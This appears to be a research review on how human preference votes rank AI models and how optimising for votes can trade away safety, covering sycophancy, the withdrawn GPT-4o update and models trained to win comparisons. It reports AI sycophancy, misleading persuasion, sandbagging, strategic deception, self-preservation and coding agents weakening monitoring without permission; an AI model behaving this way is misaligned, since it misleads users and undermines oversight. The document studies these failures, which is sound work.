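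| Version, with ties as half wins | Parameters | Error on votes used for fitting | Error on held-out votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score per model | 129 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Scores, variability and three dimensions | 645 | 17.4 | 27.1 |

The extra parameters reduced the error in wins per pair of models by 41% on the votes used for fitting but by only 1% on held-out votes, and a second measure of held-out error became slightly worse. The three dimensions therefore captured mostly noise. The choice of statistical model also hardly affected the rankings, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 among the 30 versions that Ameli and colleagues tried.

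Ameli and colleagues also drew a map of the top 50 AI models, and its arrangement largely follows the leaderboard. It was almost bound to, because the "distance" they mapped is the whole right-hand side of the formula above, which includes the gap between the two models' scores. They nonetheless consider the match notable because the mapping method did not take the scores themselves as input. A map of the λ positions alone would be a better way to look for a second quality.

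A map with more than one dimension would still be hard to interpret, because pairwise votes can't reveal how models are correlated. Ameli and colleagues show that the votes contain information only about the spread of the difference between the two models in each pair, and that estimating even this spread depends on keeping the number of dimensions small. Bakshi and colleagues point out that Ameli and colleagues never linked their estimates to model families or to the similarity of answers, so no evidence outside the votes shows what the dimensions mean.

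### Extracting features from the answers

Analysts can avoid unnamed axes by starting from the text of the answers. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtract one list from the other for each pair. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, to describe each difference using as few features as possible. It learns 32 features and uses about four for a typical pair. Using so few also limits rotation, because rotating the axes would usually spread each difference over many more features.

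A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what the pairs have in common. A second model checks the description against 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how each feature changes an answer's win rate, after adjusting for length.

| Votes | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
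| Arena | Avoids sexual content | −14 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harm votes | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

A feature for refusing emerges without anyone asking for it, and it is closely related to safety but not the same thing. Arena raters penalize refusals by close to the 35 points in Pasch's data, while Anthropic's workers reward them. The workers had answered separate questions about helpfulness and harm, which may explain part of the difference.

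The sustainability result shows that a feature's name can be misleading. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the result, because three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically center or left.

Votes can reveal a preference only about something that differs between the answers. PRISM's answers came from many AI models, and its features are mostly about style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. The Community Alignment researchers had one model write four answers with diverse values, and their features are mostly about content. If both answers to every hazardous prompt are refusals, no method can extract a preference about safety from the votes.

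The refusal feature can affect a ranking substantially. Movva and colleagues reversed the Arena votes in which it was strongest, so that the refusal won, and recalculated the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 AI models moved by at least 50 points. The effect on the public leaderboard is probably smaller, because Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding. Reversing a vote also moves a score further than deleting it would.

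Once features have been identified, they can serve as the vector model's axes, so the axes no longer have to be estimated. Movva and colleagues gave each Community Alignment rater a personal weight on each feature and estimated how widely the weights vary. The weights varied most for paragraphs versus bulleted lists, almost twice as widely as for any other feature. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning a rater's weight on this feature from 16 conversations improved predictions of that rater's other choices by only about 1%, on a measure of how well the predictions separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

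Extracted features also leave much of the voting unexplained. On average, their improvement over guessing was about two-thirds that of a model trained directly on the full text. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes a similar method, with which five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead prompt a language model to write principles that explain the votes. When Movva and colleagues tried that method on Arena, it missed the preference for unsafe answers.

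### Is safety one dimension?

So far we have treated safety as a single axis, but a chatbot that refuses to help build a weapon may still leak private information. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested whether models that do well on one such behavior also tend to do well on others. They put 24 AI models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including honesty under pressure, protecting privacy, resisting manipulation by users and accepting correction. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on a sample of 50 scenarios.

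Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 behaviors that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next best, and so on. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation and the second for 7.8%. Only the first exceeded what random data would produce. Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others, and the average correlation between behaviors was 0.54. If every correlation had been exactly 0.54, the first component would have accounted for (1 + 36 × 0.54)/37, or 55%, so its size mostly reflects that average correlation.

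The general factor summarizes some behaviors well and others poorly. It accounts for 93% of the variation in strategic deception but only 5% of the variation in sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative correlation, but the correlation was only −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero with 24 models. Petrova and Burden interpret it as a possible tension with the rest of alignment.

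One large factor doesn't mean that safety is a single trait. Developers who invest in safety training probably work on many behaviors at once, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge, and a single judge's general impression of a response could also make its scores more similar. Models can still have particular weaknesses, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did when it came first overall and averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness to adversarial users. For someone choosing a chatbot to handle medical records, the privacy score is important, and it ranged from 1.22 to 5.00 across models.

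The scores came from scripted scenarios, not votes, so they don't show whether voters notice this factor. They could provide the outside measurement that a map of votes needs. But the factor correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability across the 19 models with scores on both, so voters who rewarded only capability would seem to reward safety too. To tell the two preferences apart, an analyst needs models that break the pattern, such as Mistral Large 3, which scored 2.92 overall, slightly below the smaller Mistral Small 3.2 at 3.05.

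## What happens when developers optimise for votes

Leaderboards use people's votes to rank finished AI models, but developers also train models on votes and use votes to choose which version to release. This changes models in whatever way wins more votes, and they can become less safe in ways voters don't notice. A gap between votes and safety that hardly affects a ranking can therefore grow large when developers optimise for votes.

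### How a fixed budget favors what voters notice

Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of effort between helpfulness and safety, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the developer wants the highest value of w·h + (1 − w)·s, the best split is

share of effort on safety = (1 − w)² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

With w = 0.7, a developer wins the most votes by putting 16% of its effort into safety, although voters give safety 30% of the weight. If safety matters on only 3% of prompts, its effective weight falls from 0.3 to 0.009, and the share of effort that wins the most votes falls to about one part in 6,000.

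This developer neglects safety without reducing it, but many real changes affect both qualities. Suppose a change of tone raises perceived helpfulness by 0.1 and lowers safety by 0.5, but voters notice a safety loss of only 0.1. The overall score rises by 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 7 Arena points, so a developer who follows the votes keeps the change. After ten such changes, the new version wins 60% of votes against the original. If voters noticed the full loss, the new version would win only 31%, and the developer would have rejected the first change.

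### Choosing the most popular version

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score of 1,417 from LMArena, as Arena was then called, but it released a different version to the public from the one that earned the score. In April 2025 LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the scored version "to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a post on a software blog, quotes both Meta's announcement and LMArena's statement.

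LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Meta's Maverick. According to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked only 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. These accounts suggest that tuning for human votes can move a model far up the rankings, but they don't include a safety test of either version.

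A developer can also test many versions privately, release the one with the best score and never publish the others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who point this out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on Arena in the month before Llama 4 came out. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Some of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena replied that the 17-point difference was within the margins of error, about 20 points for each copy. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a 38-point gap that is slightly more than the roughly 34 points the margins of error could explain.

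The two sides disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

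A simple calculation supports Arena's figure for how much luck alone can raise a score. If a third of votes are ties, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 5 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 12 points. New votes after release gradually remove this error. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived.

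Real differences between versions persist as more votes come in. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average. Arena considers this a benefit. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it welcomed testing that helps developers fit models to millions of people's preferences. But a version can be more popular because it is less safe, and more votes will not correct that. Willison objected that discarding the other versions' scores also hides useful information about a developer's work. If Arena published those scores, outsiders could at least see how strongly a developer had selected for votes.

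Developers can also train on Arena's prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data. To measure the effect of training on such data, they trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena. A GPT-4o judge then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

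| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the same as Arena. The objection is fair, especially since AI judges and human voters treat refusals so differently. The experiment still suggests that a developer can more than double a win rate on Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge, though neither test measured safety.

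### Voters' taste for agreement

*Sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or praising them when they need correction, is the best-studied way for a model to become more popular and less safe. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons.

| Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
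| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two Arena answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Much of this preference is harmless because users are often right, so cases where they are wrong are a better test. When Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points among Anthropic's workers and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Each figure comes from more than 100 comparisons, which puts the margin of error at about 13 points or less, so the Arena result is imprecise but unlikely to be chance.

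Training can magnify a modest preference like this one. As well as rewarding predicted approval, RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point. If a model can give only two kinds of answer, agreeable and critical, the ideal result of this training is

odds of an agreeable answer = odds before training × exp(k·d)

where d is the log-odds that the agreeable answer wins a vote, and k is how strongly the training pursues approval. A 59% win rate gives d = 0.36. Suppose the model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time before training.

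| Strength of training, k | Share of answers that agree |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 90% |

The voters are no more biased in the last row than in the second. Real training is more complicated, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the evidence of amplification is mostly observational. It is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both cause the amplification.

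*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias toward agreement. Community Alignment is evidence against this. When its answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won only 52% of the time. Its raters came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values, while Arena's voters were choosing the answer they liked. Who votes and why seems to affect how much flattery helps an answer win.

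### How flattery affects the people who rate it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done, and the other disapproved. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Across this and two related experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

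Each participant rated one kind of answer, so these were not pairwise votes. The experiments also had no neutral version, so some of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot changing people's minds.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a study that comes close to a vote. In it, 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose one to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

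The harm was smaller when the flattering chatbot was compared with a neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a flattering chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. But in a three-week study, people who used the flattering version reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A developer who looked only at which chatbot people chose would miss this effect.

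Warning people about flattery may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 participants, some of whom were told that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make peace.

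Two other experiments suggest that people's preference for flattery has a limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on an email. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first got 81.9% right, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

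*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that participants found an AI model prompted to be more flattering less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. The 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The ordinary version also flattered people, but its advice brought the choices of people with opposing inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, it made participants slightly more accurate.

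These results are compatible if people have an ideal level of agreement, as they may for caution. They dislike a chatbot that keeps challenging them, and many also dislike one that fawns. A developer who follows votes would then stop adding flattery at some point, unlike the developer in the ten-change example. The version that voters prefer could still be much less accurate than the most accurate one. The ideal level may also depend on the subject, since people may want more agreement about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment.

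### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began restoring the earlier version on April 28. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

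The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. We would expect this from the budget argument, because giving weight to a signal that favors agreement leaves less weight for the signals that favor correction.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, although some covered subjects such as suicide. OpenAI followed the user trial over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

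The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the version did well in the trial because users returned to it more often. Return visits measure engagement rather than helpfulness. The Decoder also reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the version was too sycophantic.

The withdrawal is strong evidence that a harmful change can do well in tests of what users like. It is weaker evidence about pairwise votes, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer and OpenAI has not published the side-by-side results. The company also made several changes at once, so the thumbs ratings may account for only part of the problem.

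### Models trained on simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models directly to win comparisons and measured what else changed. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who each commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages and the simulated comments. They used GPT-4o to check 1,024 new product pitches, and as many statements and posts, for false or misleading claims.

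| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

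El and Zou's headline figures pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. Relative increases also look large when the starting rate is low. The 40% rise for Qwen's sales pitches amounts to about four more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Of the increases in the table, only the one for Qwen's social media posts is clearly too large to be due to chance.

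El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama before training and one from after. People chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly its win rate with the simulated audience. Misleading claims can't explain that gain, because they appeared in only about 3 more pitches per 1,000 after training. The model seems to have become more persuasive in other ways, and it became somewhat less honest without losing many votes.

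### Style corrections and safety training

Arena's style-controlled leaderboards remove some of the rewards for style. With one feature in the formula,

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + b(z_A − z_B)

where z is the feature, such as an answer's length or number of headings, and b is how much voters reward it. The analyst estimates b together with the scores and then ranks the models by s alone. Given the 19 percentage points of win rate that Movva and colleagues found for headings, lists and bold text, a model that always used them, against opponents that never did, would gain about 140 Arena points without the correction and none with it.

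The correction weakens the incentive only for features in the formula. A developer can still gain from a flattering tone, or from a confident false answer of ordinary length. An operator could add agreeableness as a feature, but that would also take credit away from models that agree with users who are right. To avoid this, the operator would need to know which users were wrong. Correcting for format can likewise take credit away from useful formatting, since a list of drug interactions is easier to use than a long paragraph.

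Developers also train and test for safety separately. OpenAI rewards answers for being correct and safe as well as for pleasing users, and it can block a release that fails its safety tests. In the budget example, such tests set a minimum level of safety. The developer spends enough effort to reach it and uses the rest to win votes. The minimum keeps safety from collapsing, but the developer has little reason to exceed it, and a harm that nobody tests for has no minimum. Sycophancy was one such harm until OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. The company then promised to test for it and to block releases over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

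Selecting for votes can also make models safer. If a developer releases the most popular of N versions, the average change in safety, in standard deviations, is

r × m_N

Here r is the correlation between popularity and safety among the versions, and m_N is how many standard deviations the best of N versions usually is above the average. For 27 versions, m_N is about 2.0, so safety rises by about 0.6 standard deviations if r is 0.3 and falls by the same amount if r is −0.3.

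Several earlier results suggest that r can be positive. The second and third most preferred models in the clinicians' study had two of the three lowest rates of harmlessness failures. Petrova and Burden found that more capable models usually behaved better. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the RLHF experiments, accuracy and predicted approval both rose.

But the first two results compare models from different companies, and those models differ greatly in capability. Private versions of one model are probably about equally capable and differ more in tone, so r could be negative among them even if it is positive across the whole leaderboard. A developer could check this by running its safety tests on every version it sends to Arena.

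## Reporting safety and helpfulness without merging them

An operator who asks raters about helpfulness and safety separately still has to decide what to publish. Suppose the votes give three AI models these Bradley–Terry scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 |

### Two rankings or a Pareto front

The easiest way to publish the results is as two rankings: A, B, C on helpfulness and B, C, A on safety. The ranks alone don't show that A trails C by 0.6 on safety while C trails B by only 0.1, so the scores should appear beside the ranks.

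Princeton HAL's *Safety on GAIA*, a leaderboard for agents that carry out general assistant tasks, has separate columns for accuracy and safety. The nine safest agents all have safety scores that round to 1.00, but their accuracy ranges from 20.0% to 74.7%. A safety ranking alone would not show that the agent in first place is right only 28.1% of the time. The safety score itself combines separate measures, and the same nine agents range from 1.00 down to 0.33 in the harm column.

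One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. In the example, B dominates C because it beats C on both qualities, so anyone who cares only about helpfulness and safety has no reason to choose C. The *Pareto front* is the set of models that no other model dominates, which here is A and B. An operator can find the front without choosing a weight, because it depends only on the order of the models on each quality.

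The front is usually short. If helpfulness and safety were unrelated, the expected number of models on it, out of the 427 on Arena's text leaderboard, would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/427 ≈ 6.6

Adding a third, unrelated quality, such as price, would raise this to about 23. In the clinicians' study, three of the twelve models (GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat) are on the front for preference and harmlessness failures. The models answered different cases, so testing them on the same cases might produce a different front.

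A model can be on the front without being worth recommending. The most helpful model is always on it, however dangerous it is, and a model that refuses everything can be on it because it is the safest. Small estimation errors can also change which models are on the front. If the estimated gaps between B and C each have a standard error of 0.1, there is an 18% chance that C will appear safer or more helpful than B and join the front.

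### Thresholds and weights

An operator can set a *safety threshold*, exclude models that score below it, and rank the rest by helpfulness. With a threshold of 0 on the safety scale, B comes first and C second. With a threshold of −0.5, all three models qualify and A comes first. Thresholds suit harm to people who have no vote, such as someone whose partner wants to read their messages, because being more useful to the user can't make up for that harm.

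Two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of a limit, and a model exactly at the limit will pass about half the time. An operator can instead require strong evidence that a model meets the limit. If the limit is one harmful answer per 100 hazardous prompts, a model has to answer 299 varied prompts without a harmful answer before the operator can be 95% confident that it meets the limit. A limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 prompts.

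A *weighted index* ranks models by w·h + (1 − w)·s, where w is the weight on helpfulness. Model A leads model B by 0.4 on helpfulness and trails by 0.7 on safety, so A ranks higher only if 0.4w > 0.7(1 − w), which means w must be above 0.7/1.1, or about 64%.

| Weight on helpfulness | Order |
| --- | --- |
| Below 50% | B, C, A |
| 50% to 64% | B, A, C |
| Above 64% | A, B, C |

An operator who publishes these switching points lets readers look up the ranking for their own weight.

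Some models on the front can't come first under any weighting. Suppose a fourth model, D, scores 0.35 on helpfulness and −0.05 on safety. Neither A nor B beats D on both qualities. But on a chart of the two scores, D lies just below the straight line between A and B, so one of them always has a higher weighted sum. With a safety minimum of −0.1, D would come first. The choice between a threshold and an index can therefore matter as much as the choice of minimum or weights.

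### A game with several criteria

In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) developed a method that can reproduce any weighted index and can also pick winners that no index would. They treat the choice as a game in which one player picks a lottery, which gives each option a probability of being used, and an opponent picks the option that does best against it.

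With a single criterion, some lottery always wins at least half of its comparisons with every option, even if the votes contain a cycle. There may be no lottery that does this on several criteria at once. The operator therefore states a *target set*, the combinations of win rates that would be acceptable, and looks for the lottery whose worst result comes closest to it. Bhatia and colleagues call this lottery the *Blackwell winner*, after David Blackwell, whose work on games they adapted.

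Suppose the target for A, B and C is a win rate of at least 50% on both qualities. The table gives each choice's lowest win rate against any of the three models, counting a model against itself as 50%.

| Choice | Lowest on helpfulness | Lowest on safety | Largest shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| C | 35% | 48% | 15 points |
| A 37% of the time, B 63% | 44% | 44% | 6 points |

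The mixture in the last row is the Blackwell winner. If the operator lowers the target to 40% on both qualities, B meets it without mixing.

Bhatia and colleagues tested the method on simulated self-driving cars. Fifty people compared five driving policies on overall preference and on five criteria, including speed and risk of collision. One policy won overall and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. They had also fixed two target sets in advance, both favoring safer driving, and each produced a mixture of policies. In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred one mixture to the overall winner, but 71% preferred the overall winner to the other mixture.

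The reported p-value for the successful mixture is 0.03. Since either mixture could have succeeded, correcting for two tests would double it to about 0.06, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The opposite results also show that the choice of target set needs as much justification as the choice of weights.

Mixing makes less sense for chatbots than for cars. A car that alternates between fast and cautious driving may give a tolerable ride, but a person who asks a chatbot about warfarin and ibuprofen gets only one answer. Under the mixture above, that answer comes from the less safe model 37% of the time.

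The method also needs far more votes than a Bradley–Terry fit because it estimates every pair's win rate separately. The number of votes needed grows with the square of the number of models. Ignoring constant factors, an operator would need about 20,000 votes to estimate win rates on two qualities to within 5 percentage points for five models, and 146 million for 427 models. An operator could use the method on a shortlist but not on a whole leaderboard.

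### Scales without a common unit

A weighted index treats one unit of helpfulness as comparable to one unit of safety. On Bradley–Terry scales, as on Thurstone's, the size of a unit depends on how consistently raters vote. Fitting the helpfulness and safety scales together, as Davidson and Bradley do, doesn't change this.

If the operator hires a less careful panel, whose safety judgments contain twice as much random error, every gap on the safety scale shrinks by half. A's safety deficit against B falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and A now overtakes B once helpfulness has more than 47% of the weight. An index with equal weights would rank A first, although neither model has changed.

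The operator could rescale the safety and helpfulness scores so that both have the same spread across models. But then the units would depend on which models are on the list. Adding one extremely dangerous model would widen the spread in safety, so rescaling would shrink the safety gaps between the other models.

Safety and helpfulness are easier to weigh against each other when they are reported as real outcomes. Suppose that on the same 1,000 prompts, A completes 820 tasks and gives six harmful answers, while B completes 780 and gives two. A's 40 extra tasks come with four extra harmful answers, so A is the better choice only for someone who thinks a harmful answer is less bad than ten failed tasks. People will disagree about how many failed tasks are as bad as one harmful answer, and the number will depend on the kind of harm, but they can at least picture what they are comparing.

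Arena's factuality ranking, published in July 2026, is a weighted index with this difficulty. Arena took about 130,000 comparisons from its text leaderboard, extracted the checkable claims from the answers, and had AI agents with web search estimate the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison on factuality. Arena then fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to both the votes and the factuality results, with a default weight of 25% on factuality. Users have to switch the ranking on.

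Arena puts the two signals on a common scale by adjusting the factuality results until their variance matches that of the votes. This makes the index reproducible, but it doesn't establish how many false claims a more likable answer should offset. Arena writes that with the 25% weight on factuality, models that are not factual will be essentially unable to top the leaderboard. That seems too strong, because if the combined score is close to a weighted average, a model that leads by 24 points on votes loses its lead only if it trails by more than 72 points on factuality.

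Arena states the weight it gives factuality and charts how each model's score changes as that weight goes from 0% to 100%. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight increases. Under its rules, an answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one, and Arena relies on the votes to penalize answers that avoid errors by telling the user nothing.

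### The safest of several unsafe models

Bradley–Terry scores are relative, so some model ranks first on safety even if all of them are dangerous. Suppose two models fail independently, and raters call a tie whenever both answers are harmless or both are harmful. Then

safer model's win rate = 50% + (other model's failure rate − its own failure rate) / 2

A model that fails on 1% of prompts wins 55% of safety comparisons against one that fails on 11%, and so does a model that fails on 41% against one that fails on 51%. If an operator publishes only the comparisons, readers can't tell these two cases apart.

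Arena's first safety leaderboard for agents, released on December 3, 2026, reports absolute rates instead. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Arena picked 735 harmful requests out of 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models worked in a sandbox with no internet access, and other AI models judged whether they had really helped with the requests.

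On average, the models complied with harmful requests in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, ranked safest at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied most often, at 44.2%. The safest model still helped with about one harmful request in 28, which readers could not learn from its rank alone.

The leaderboard's failure rates also depend on how its operator defines failure. When Arena counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of the five attempts, the average rate rose to 28.8% and the rate for MiniMax M3.1 Flash to 68.3%. Some models used a tool before they refused, so a person comparing only the final replies could judge such a refusal safe.

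Absolute rates still depend on the prompts. The 15% applies to requests that Arena chose because a model should refuse them, so it doesn't estimate how often these models do harm in ordinary use. Arena's rates can be compared across models because every model got the same requests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that in 1.9% of sessions in one collection, coding agents weakened monitoring or review without permission in ways it classed as severe. It warns against comparing its per-model rates, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

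### How many votes a safety ranking needs

If one model's true win rate is a distance d from 50%, the number of votes needed to detect the difference is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4d²)

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of ordinary prompts are hazardous.

| True win rate on safety | Votes on hazardous prompts | Ordinary votes that would contain them |
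| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 19,600 | 980,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 245,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 39,000 |
| 60% | 200 | 10,000 |

Telling 52% from 50% therefore takes 245,000 ordinary votes on one pair of models, or 4,900 if the operator chooses only hazardous prompts.

These figures treat each pair of models separately, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit also uses votes against shared opponents. In LMArena's public set of about 140,000 votes, the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 1,124 with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. With margins of that size, an analyst could usually detect a true win rate of 52% between two models. If only 2% of the votes were on hazardous prompts and the analyst used only those, the margin would be about 46 points, and the true win rate would have to be about 63% for the analyst to detect it as reliably.

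Letting raters call ties can further reduce the number of votes needed. Suppose one model fails on 5% of hazardous prompts and another on 1%. If raters have to pick a side and choose at random when the answers are equally safe, the safer model wins 52% of the time, and detecting the difference takes 4,900 votes. If raters can call a tie, it takes about 280, because random choices no longer add noise to the data.

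Labeling each answer as harmful or harmless is just as efficient. The same 280 prompts would detect the difference, and the operator would also learn both failure rates.

The prompts also have to vary. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of attempts. If those attempts had been independent, it would have failed at least once on 95% of requests. It did so on 68.3%, because it tended to treat a request the same way each time. By a rough calculation from the two observed rates, its 3,675 runs contain about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

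### Reversing the clinicians' votes

Elhassan and colleagues propose using safety ratings to correct votes before ranking the models. If a clinician prefers one answer but rates the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the analyst reverses the vote. The analyst then refits the Bradley–Terry model to the changed votes to get the adjusted ranking. They report that the order changed materially and that several of the more conservative models moved up.

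The rule has a logical flaw. When the two ratings conflict, it reverses the clinician's vote whichever answer they prefer. Suppose a clinician rates answer 1 as more accurate and answer 2 as more harmless. The analyst would reverse a vote for answer 1 because answer 2 was rated higher on harmlessness, and would reverse a vote for answer 2 because answer 1 was rated higher on accuracy.

It also ignores the size of a difference. An answer rated +1 for harmlessness is acceptable, but it would lose its vote to an answer rated +2, just as a dangerous answer would. The caption to the paper's chart of the new ranking describes a narrower and more sensible rule, under which a rating overrides a vote only if the clinician flagged an answer as unsafe or inaccurate.

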